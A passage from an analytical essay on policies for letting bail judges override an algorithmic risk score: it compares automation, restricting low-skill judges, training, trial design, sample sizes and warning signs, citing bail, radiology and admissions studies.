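If training improves every low-skill judge by the same amount, it must cut their excess misconduct from 3.5 points to about 0.4 to match full automation. At 0.4%, 7,800 releases would produce about 31 extra failures, roughly offsetting the 33 that the high-skill judges avoid. To match the constraint, training must cut the excess to zero. Halving the excess would leave the court with about 104 more failures than under automation, though far fewer than under free override.

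Consistency alone would not be enough either. The low-skill judges would still be 0.7 to 1.0 points worse than the algorithm, and the court's total would be between about +20 and +45.

Training might instead lift some people to the high-skill level and do nothing for others. If it works with probability $p$, the total is $240 - 390p$, which beats full automation when $p$ is above 62% and the constraint when $p$ is above 70%. The 70% threshold is the harm a weak judge does (3.5) divided by the gap between weak and strong judges (5.0), so it would be the same in a court with fewer weak judges.

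None of the training trials described earlier measured that probability for people who override a risk score. The most relevant evidence is on doctors who learned of a treatment guideline and still departed from it in over 40% of cases, and it does not suggest that the probability is near 70%. But training is the only one of these policies that could reach −150.

### Which ranking changes first

These totals depend on four assumptions, none of them quite true: that the court labels every judge correctly, that the gap between the groups is real, that training works immediately and that nobody's behaviour changes under a new policy.

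**Misidentified judges.** If the court mislabels a share $m$ of each group's cases, the constraint's total becomes $-33 + 306m$. Nearly all the damage comes from weak judges who keep their override rights, because there are more of them and each does more harm than a strong judge does good. The constraint is worse than full automation when $m$ exceeds 11%.

Another organisation can calculate its own limit by dividing the benefit from its good overriders by the sum of that benefit and the harm from its bad ones. Here, that is 33 / (33 + 273), or about 11%. If weak judges handled only half the cases, the limit would be 30%.

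Whether a court can stay below its limit depends largely on how many cases it has on record for each judge. If the court restricts any judge whose measured score is above +1.1, as in the earlier example with a 90% cut-off, the constraint would give about −13 with 600 cases per judge, which is still better than automation. With 300 cases per judge, it would give about +11.

**Exaggerated gaps.** The rough correction for luck used earlier puts the low-skill group at about +3.1 and the high-skill group at about zero. The constraint and full automation then tie. Training could at best match them, and only if it never failed. Allowing for the high-skill judges' shorter records puts them nearer +0.4, which would make the constraint slightly worse than automation. This correction overlaps with the previous one, since much of the exaggeration comes from mediocre judges who landed in the high-skill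 group by luck, so a court shouldn't apply both in full.

Training delays any improvement because weak judges keep hearing cases while they train. If training takes up a share $d$ of the period the court cares about, it beats the constraint only when $p(1-d)$ is above 0.70. A programme that takes one year can't beat the constraint over a three-year period, even if it works for every judge. If it works for 90% of judges, it needs a period of about four and a half years to match the constraint.

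A new policy may change how the remaining judges decide. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions, perhaps by shielding them from blame if something goes wrong.

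When most of a court must follow the algorithm, a judge who still departs from it stands out more. If the skilled judges stopped overriding in response, the constraint would have no advantage over automation. Official recognition as a good overrider could instead make a judge overconfident.

The table shows each change on its own, with training that works for 80% of low-skill judges:

| Assumption | Free override | Full automation | Constraint | Training |
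|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages at face value | +240 | 0 | −33 | −72 |
| 10% of each group mislabelled | +240 | 0 | −2 | −41 |
| Group gap corrected for luck | +242 | 0 | 0 | +48 |
| Training takes the first of three years | +240 | 0 | −33 | +32 |
| Skilled judges stop overriding when colleagues are restricted | +240 | 0 | 0 | −72 |

The constraint's lead over full automation is the first ranking to go. It needs only modest mislabelling, or an ordinary correction for luck. Training moves around more, but its place was never secure, because nobody knows the success rate. Free override is last in every row, and the average gap of 2.4 points is about five times its standard error, so that result depends much less on the details. (It does still depend on the extrapolation behind the average.)

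A court that makes judges follow the algorithm must also choose a cut-off. The comparison above matches the algorithm's release rate to each judge's, which in practice would require a different cut-off for each judge. The tool's official cut-off would release 84.5% of defendants, slightly more than the judges' average of 83%. For every 10,000 people now released, it would release about 180 more, and based on the study's estimates, about 50 of those would commit misconduct. A small change in the cut-off can therefore add more misconduct than the court would prevent by exempting its best judges.

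### Restricting judges while they train

A court can combine constraint and training by making the weak judges follow the algorithm while they train, then restoring their override rights if they pass a test. The training period adds no failures compared with constraint alone, whereas a year of training under free override adds 273 failures for every 10,000 releases.

The benefit depends on the test. Let $a$ be the chance that a judge who has improved passes, and $b$ the chance that one who hasn't improved passes anyway. The total is then

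$$-33 - 117pa + 273(1-p)b.$$

If training works for half the judges, and the test for regaining override rights passes 80% of those who improve and 10% of the others, the total is −66. That is twice the benefit of the constraint alone. With everyone free to override, the same training would have left the court at +45. If training works for only a fifth of the judges, the same test gives −30, slightly worse than never restoring anyone's rights. Passing only 5% of the judges who didn't improve brings that total to −41, so a court should use a stricter test when it has less confidence in its training.

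If scores are as noisy as in the earlier worked example, a test would need about 275 cases per judge for a 10% rate of mistaken passes and about 380 for 5%. The cases must be new, and even then a judge who scored badly will tend to score better by chance when tested again.

All this assumes that successful training makes a judge better than the algorithm. If it only makes her as good as the algorithm, as the corrected figures imply, restoring her override rights won't reduce misconduct, and every judge passed by mistake will increase it. The court might still want to restore them as a safeguard against software faults, but it should be clear that this is the reason.

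### Why one threshold for everyone can do harm

A court might prefer a milder rule that leaves judges free to choose whom to release but requires them all to release the same share of defendants. The study of radiologists mentioned at the start, *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021), explains why this can backfire. It separates skill from thresholds using two figures for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients she diagnoses with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share of patients whom she doesn't diagnose but who are diagnosed with pneumonia on a return visit within ten days.

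Radiologists received patients nearly at random, so differences in these rates reflect the radiologists. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The same move across miss rates would raise the chance of a missed diagnosis from 0.2% to 1.8%.

A radiologist who diagnoses more patients than another and still misses more must be less skilled. The same is true if she diagnoses fewer patients but her extra misses outnumber the difference in diagnoses, since caution alone can't explain that many misses.

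Many pairs fit neither pattern, so Chan and colleagues added a model. In the model, each radiologist receives a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is strong enough. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the patient's true state. This correlation averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Preference is how much worse the radiologist considers a miss than a false alarm. On average, radiologists treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm.

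Giving everyone the same skill would remove 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates. Giving everyone the same preferences would remove 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and have no significant effect on misses.

A radiologist who thinks a miss is 6.71 times as bad should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 1 / 7.71, or about 13%. Imagine two radiologists who each see 100 patients with a faint shadow on the X-ray. The skilled one has already spotted most of the real cases by other signs, so only 5 of her 100 have pneumonia and she rightly sends them home. The other has spotted fewer, so 20 of hers have it and she rightly treats them all. Counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 6.71, these invented figures give:

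| Rule for faint shadows | Skilled radiologist's loss | Less skilled radiologist's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses her own threshold | 34 | 80 | 114 |
| Nobody treats them | 34 | 134 | 168 |
| Everybody treats them | 95 | 80 | 175 |

Either common rule makes things worse. In the full model, the best single threshold reduced false alarms but increased misses, and welfare fell. A planner who wrongly assumed equal skill would have predicted a modest gain from the same rule.

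Combining the readings of two randomly paired radiologists did much better, closing 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. Chan and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because two people reading the same image may make the same mistake. A common threshold did best when the planner's view of the relative harm of misses and false alarms was very different from the radiologists', for example if she didn't mind misses at all.

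The pattern is similar in the bail court. If its judges were equally skilled, those who released more people should have had higher misconduct rates, but Angelova and colleagues found no such relationship (a slope of −0.05, with a standard error of 0.08). A fixed release rate would therefore not improve a judge's poor ranking of defendants, and might prevent the judge from sensibly adjusting for it. Automation avoids this problem by replacing both the ranking and the threshold.

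### What the errors cost

The study's cost estimates help show how much a court should spend on these policies. Automating release decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year and save about $2.8 million, or roughly $9,300 per offence prevented. The average gap implies that only about 220 extra people a year commit misconduct, so some of them may account for several of the 300 offences.

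At a round $10,000 per person, free override costs $2.4 million more than full automation for every 10,000 releases, a little over a year's worth in this city. The constraint saves a further $330,000, which has to cover scoring the judges and hearing their appeals. Training that always worked would be worth $1.17 million more than the constraint, or about $27,000 a year for each of the 43 low-skill judges. If training worked 80% of the time, its value per judge would fall to about $9,000 a year.

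The researchers deliberately used the lowest available cost estimate for each type of offence, so every offence against a person, including murder, has the cost of an assault. Higher costs would justify spending more on scoring and training, but they wouldn't change how the policies rank as long as every group's errors were equally serious.

The comparison also depends on the cost of staff time. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated firms that use people, machines or both, and found that the combination can be worse than either alone when its performance doesn't cover the cost of both. In his set-up, if human work leaves a margin of 50 cents per dollar of output before any losses from errors, and machine work leaves 80, the combination leaves 30. A machine that performs at 60% would then earn 48 cents, more than a flawless team. But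 if its errors cost another 40 cents, the team would earn much more. These figures are assumptions, so they don't establish how often this happens, but they show why paying for human review makes more sense in bail decisions, where errors are more serious, than in stock control.

The study's other estimate is that releasing everybody would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or nearly $30,000 per person. Even if 30% of them committed misconduct, at a cost of $10,000 each, the total would be only about $6 million. On these numbers, the court's choice of threshold for release matters about 20 times as much as the quality of its overrides.

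That comparison is less reliable than it appears. The earnings estimate comes from research on randomly assigned judges, which mainly describes defendants on whom judges disagree, so it may not hold for people whom almost every judge would jail. The comparison also uses low offence costs, which favour release. At a 30% misconduct rate, the gain would disappear if misconduct cost about $100,000 per person who committed it, which is quite possible if some of it is serious violence. Still, a court may benefit more from reviewing its threshold than from spending years measuring override skill.

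The misconduct rate and the dollar figures do not include the value of liberty or the harm to a family when a parent is in jail. They also leave out racial gaps and the defendant's chance to be heard by someone who can change the decision, both discussed earlier.

### Choosing a policy

The table below gives recommendations based on this comparison. A wide spread of skill means some people clearly beat the algorithm and others clearly do worse. Identification is good if the organisation can keep its mislabelling below the limit calculated above (11% in the bail example). Where the law requires a person with real power over each decision, "automate" means the algorithm's output stands unless that person changes it.

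The bail court falls between two rows. It can identify many of its weak judges with confidence, but not its few strong ones.

| Spread of skill | Quality of identification | Cost of errors | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, nearly everyone worse than the algorithm | Not needed | Low | Automate, and give staff a way to report faults |
| Narrow, nearly everyone worse | Not needed | High | Automate, with review by a small group whose skill has been tested |
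| Narrow, nearly everyone better | Not needed | Low or high | Free override |
| Wide, most people worse | Poor | Low | Automate most cases, and let staff decide a random sample to build up their records |
| Wide, most people worse | Poor | High | Automate with review, and score staff on closed files |
| Wide, most people worse | Good | Low or high | Restrict the weak, train them meanwhile, and restore their rights after a passed test |
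| Wide, most people better | Poor | Low or high | Free override with training for everyone, or a general cap if staff know which of their overrides matter most |
| Wide, most people better | Good | Low | Cap the weak individuals' overrides |
| Wide, most people better | Good | High | Suspend the weak individuals' override rights, or move their cases to stronger colleagues |

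## Testing the policy in operation

Past records come from people working under the old rule, and people may behave differently under a new one. In June 2011, a Kentucky law made release without money bail the recommended outcome for every defendant with a low or moderate risk score. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* estimates that full compliance would have raised the share of these defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points. The share actually rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%, because the median judge rejected the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

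### How people respond to a new rule

The recommendation did change some decisions. Kentucky's judges set bail by telephone, in a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. Before the law, the officer could already tell them whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law did not change the scoring but added a recommendation, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. Using about 131,000 cases, she compared defendants just below the recommendation's cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law. For these marginal cases, the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%, the 30% to 40% increase mentioned earlier.

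The recommendation changed judges' decisions, which it should not have done if they had wanted only the prediction. Albright therefore thinks it made mistakes less risky for judges by letting them share the blame with the legislature. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low-risk.

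This fits the blame explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody measured what the judges feared. The law also required judges to give a reason for each override, which may have discouraged some overrides even though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Some judges may also have been doing what the legislature wanted.

Elections can also change how judges use an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues compared 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who did not, across 38,953 bail hearings. As described earlier, the judges facing re-election briefly followed recommendations to detain more often before the election. Since misconduct barely changed, the researchers concluded that public scrutiny had not led judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

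The study could still have missed a small benefit, because the algorithm recommended detention for only a fifth of defendants. If judges jailed an extra 10% of that group, and 30% of those people would have committed misconduct, the misconduct rate across all defendants would fall by 0.6 percentage points. Whether or not there was a benefit, a court that tested a new policy in the months before an election could record a level of compliance that would not last.

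People who can override a recommendation may also feel more confident without being more accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people to predict American pupils' results in a maths test. Each received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, and the two sources were equally accurate. Some had to accept the recommendation, while others could change it and did so 63% of the time. Those who could change it missed by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the other group, yet they were more confident in their predictions.

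Participants also changed the least accurate quarter of recommendations less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and made smaller changes to them. But participants saw only the facts the model used, so they had no way to tell when a pupil had done much better or worse than those facts suggested, which is when the model made large errors. The child-welfare staff who caught faulty scores could look up the underlying records. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who have information the model lacks, but it is a good reason not to judge a policy by how confident the staff feel.

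Professionals sometimes react very little to a score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for 73% of applicants. The researchers randomised which score the admissions officers saw. Applicants whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted (standard error 0.33), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

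The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so the data can't rule out an effect of about 1 percentage point, which would mean a quarter more admissions. They also can't show whether the officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences. The officers may have reacted less than Kentucky's judges because the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, without a recommendation.

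The experiment's design is worth copying. An organisation with two equally good versions of its software can randomise which version staff see. It can then measure how much staff rely on the software without giving anyone a score it believes to be worse.

An algorithmic tool may change decisions without changing outcomes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials saw the Public Safety Assessment's scores and recommendation in a random half of bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without cash bail with the tool and 58% without it. But the rate of new criminal activity was 28% with the tool and 27% without it. Missed hearings, days in jail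 and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found in the trial's interim data that the tool raised agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points. The researchers' best guesses are that the tool was poor at sorting defendants by risk and that bail decisions changed the behaviour of only about 5% of them. If the 5% estimate is right, the tool could have changed the outcome for about 3 defendants in 1,000, however good its advice was.

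### Designing the trial

A court that wants to compare free override with a new policy could run a trial as follows.

1. Choose what to randomise. A court can switch caps, approval rules and automation on and off by shift. Each judge then works under both rules, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Training doesn't switch off, so a trial of training has to randomise judges. Neither design will reveal whether unrestricted judges become more cautious because their colleagues are restricted. For that, the court needs a comparison with another courthouse.
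2. Fix the outcome, the follow-up period and the analysis before the first case. A bail court could use the bail study's definition of misconduct. The court should also set the algorithm's cut-off so that both rules release about the same share of defendants, because a policy can reduce misconduct simply by jailing more people.
3. Record the score, the recommendation, the software version, the judge's own decision, any override and its reason, and who made the final decision. Kentucky's records did not show whether judges had discussed the risk level before the law required it. Albright had to estimate that they had used it in about 80% of cases, which is why her main result is a range.
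4. Give defendants the same information under both rules. If those in one group learn that a computer decided their release, they may behave differently for that reason alone.

Randomisation also avoids much of the difficulty of measuring from past records, where nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose each rule applies to 1,000 similar defendants. Under free override, judges release 800 people, of whom 120 commit misconduct. Under the new rule, the court releases 780, of whom 95 commit misconduct, so harmful releases fall by 25.

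The court has also released 685 harmless people instead of 680. Both groups started with about the same number of harmless people, so the court must have jailed about 5 fewer of them under the new rule. It therefore made about 30 fewer mistakes in total, even though it never learns how many harmless people it jailed under either rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this comparison works when a trial randomises who sees a recommendation. The same reasoning applies to override rules, as long as they affect defendants only through the decision.

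### How many cases it takes

For a base rate $p$ and a difference $d$ between two equal groups, the usual approximation for the number of observed outcomes each group needs is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the misconduct rate is 15% and the difference is 2.4 percentage points, the average gap in the bail study, $n$ is about 3,500 released defendants in each group. Only released defendants have outcomes, so at a release rate of 83% the court needs about 4,200 cases in each group.

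The table applies the formula to other comparisons, using the bail court's caseload of about 11,000 a year. The last column excludes the wait for outcomes, which was two years in Dane County.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Outcomes needed per group | Time to collect the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override and full automation, all judges | 2.4 | 3,500 | 9 months |
| The same, low-skill judges only, corrected for luck | 3.1 | 2,100 | 7 months |
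| A policy that closes half the average gap | 1.2 | 13,900 | 3 years |
| Full automation and restricting only the low-skill judges | 0.33 | 184,000 | 40 years |

A trial can therefore show a court whether free override makes its decisions much worse, but the expected difference between exempting the best judges and automating everything is too small for a trial to detect. The court will have to choose between those two policies on other grounds, such as law, cost or the value of a check on faulty software.

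These numbers are correct only if cases are independent, but cases decided by the same judge tend to have similar results. In a trial that randomises judges, $n$ has to be multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of outcomes per judge and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between judges. If true skill has a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier worked example, $\rho$ is about 0.003. With 31 judges in each group, the trial then needs about 5,300 outcomes per group, or 14 months of cases, instead of 3,500.

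With only ten judges in each group, no number of cases would make the comparison reliable, because one group could easily have better judges by luck and more cases would not remove that difference. A small office should randomise by shift instead of by judge, or join a trial with other offices.

### Why some cases need free overrides

Once a trial of oversight policies ends, the court may want to apply the better one to every case. If judges must then follow the algorithm and misconduct rises, the court can't tell whether the algorithm has got worse or the defendants have become riskier. Letting judges override the algorithm freely in a random share of cases provides a comparison, because both groups of cases have the same mix of defendants. It also shows what happens when judges release some defendants the algorithm would have jailed.

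The free cases also show whether a restricted judge has improved. She can keep recording what she would have decided, but she may take less care when her answer has no effect, as the fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident.

Suppose the bail court automates 90% of its cases and leaves a random 10% to its judges. The judges then decide about 1,100 cases a year and release the defendant in about 910 of them. If they are still 2.4 points worse than the algorithm, this leads to about 22 extra failures a year. But it also lets the court reliably detect a change of about 3.5 points in the gap between judges and algorithm within a year, and smaller changes over a longer period.

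This is enough to monitor the algorithm but far too little to assess an individual judge, who would have only about 18 free cases a year on average. A judge who wants her override rights back therefore needs a test on closed files or a larger share of live cases.

### Warning signs

The court should decide in advance which signs would make it investigate. The causes below are possibilities to check, since most of these signs can also have harmless explanations.

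| Warning sign | Possible cause | First check | Response if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides near zero | Staff approve without reading, or fear blame | Mix closed files with wrong scores into the queue | Reduce caseloads, and have staff record a view before they see the score |
| Caps always used up | The cap is too tight, or staff treat it as a target | Compare the results of the first and last overrides in each period | Raise the cap if the last ones help, lower it if they do harm |
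| Sudden rise in overrides by skilled staff | Faulty data or a new kind of case | Rescore old files and read the recorded reasons | Suspend the algorithm for the cases affected |
| Changed population | A new law, policing practice or source of referrals | Compare recent scores and inputs with last year's | Return affected cases to people until the algorithm is retested |
| Overrides fall mainly on one group | Bias, or an algorithm that is less accurate for that group | Compare outcomes at the same score | Require approval for those overrides, or correct the algorithm |

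The overall override rate can hide a problem. RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia, predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Its users agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, although only about 18% of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend are correct. Much of that agreement may be sensible if most prisoners get a low rating. An agency should calculate the rate separately for each type of recommendation, since the rates can differ as widely as they did in the bail study.

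A rise in overrides by skilled staff deserves the quickest response because they are the people most likely to notice a fault, but the court still needs to allow for chance. If a group of skilled judges hears 200 cases a month and normally overrides 18% of them, the court should expect about 36 overrides a month, and anything from 25 to 47 would be unremarkable. A suitable threshold for concern is about 52, since a higher count would be very unlikely by chance. The threshold should be this high because the court checks every month. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of years would have at least one.

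Kentucky's law also changed the population of defendants who came before bail judges. Besides adding the recommendation, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so some defendants no longer saw a bail judge. Albright excluded those offences so that the change would not distort her results, and a court comparing its own figures before and after such a law would have to do the same.

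A court should also look at overrides by group. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's earlier finding that Kentucky judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A rule meant to reduce detention can therefore widen a racial gap if judges follow it unevenly.

### Restoring rights and suspending the algorithm

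A restricted judge should know what she has to do to regain her override rights. In the earlier calculations, a test needed about 380 new cases to keep mistaken passes down to 5%. The average judge in this court hears about 180 cases a year, so a test on live cases alone would take about two years. She could work through closed files in weeks. If she passes, the court could let her override in a random half of her cases for six months. That would be about 45 cases, too few for a reliable new score but enough to show whether she overrides far more often than she did in the test.

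She should regain her rights immediately if the original score turns out to have been based on incorrect records. The court should also review every restriction when it replaces the algorithm.

The conditions for suspending the algorithm should depend on how quickly the problem can do harm. A data fault can affect hundreds of people in a day, so the court should stop using the scores as soon as a fixed set of test files produces unexpected results or important inputs are missing. A staff member who suspects a fault should be able to trigger this check without approval. The court should have more evidence before acting on a gradual decline. It could suspend the algorithm if it does worse than people in the free cases by a margin fixed in advance, after allowing for chance. If someone the algorithm recommended releasing commits a serious crime, the court should check that file, but a single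 case is very little evidence about the algorithm's accuracy.

The court also needs a plan for cases that arrive during a suspension. If only the latest version of the software is faulty, the court can return to the previous one. Otherwise judges must decide without a score, and those who had lost their override rights would have full discretion. Where possible, the court should give their cases to colleagues with better records. It should also rescore the cases the fault affected, starting with those of people still in jail, because they are the ones it can still help.
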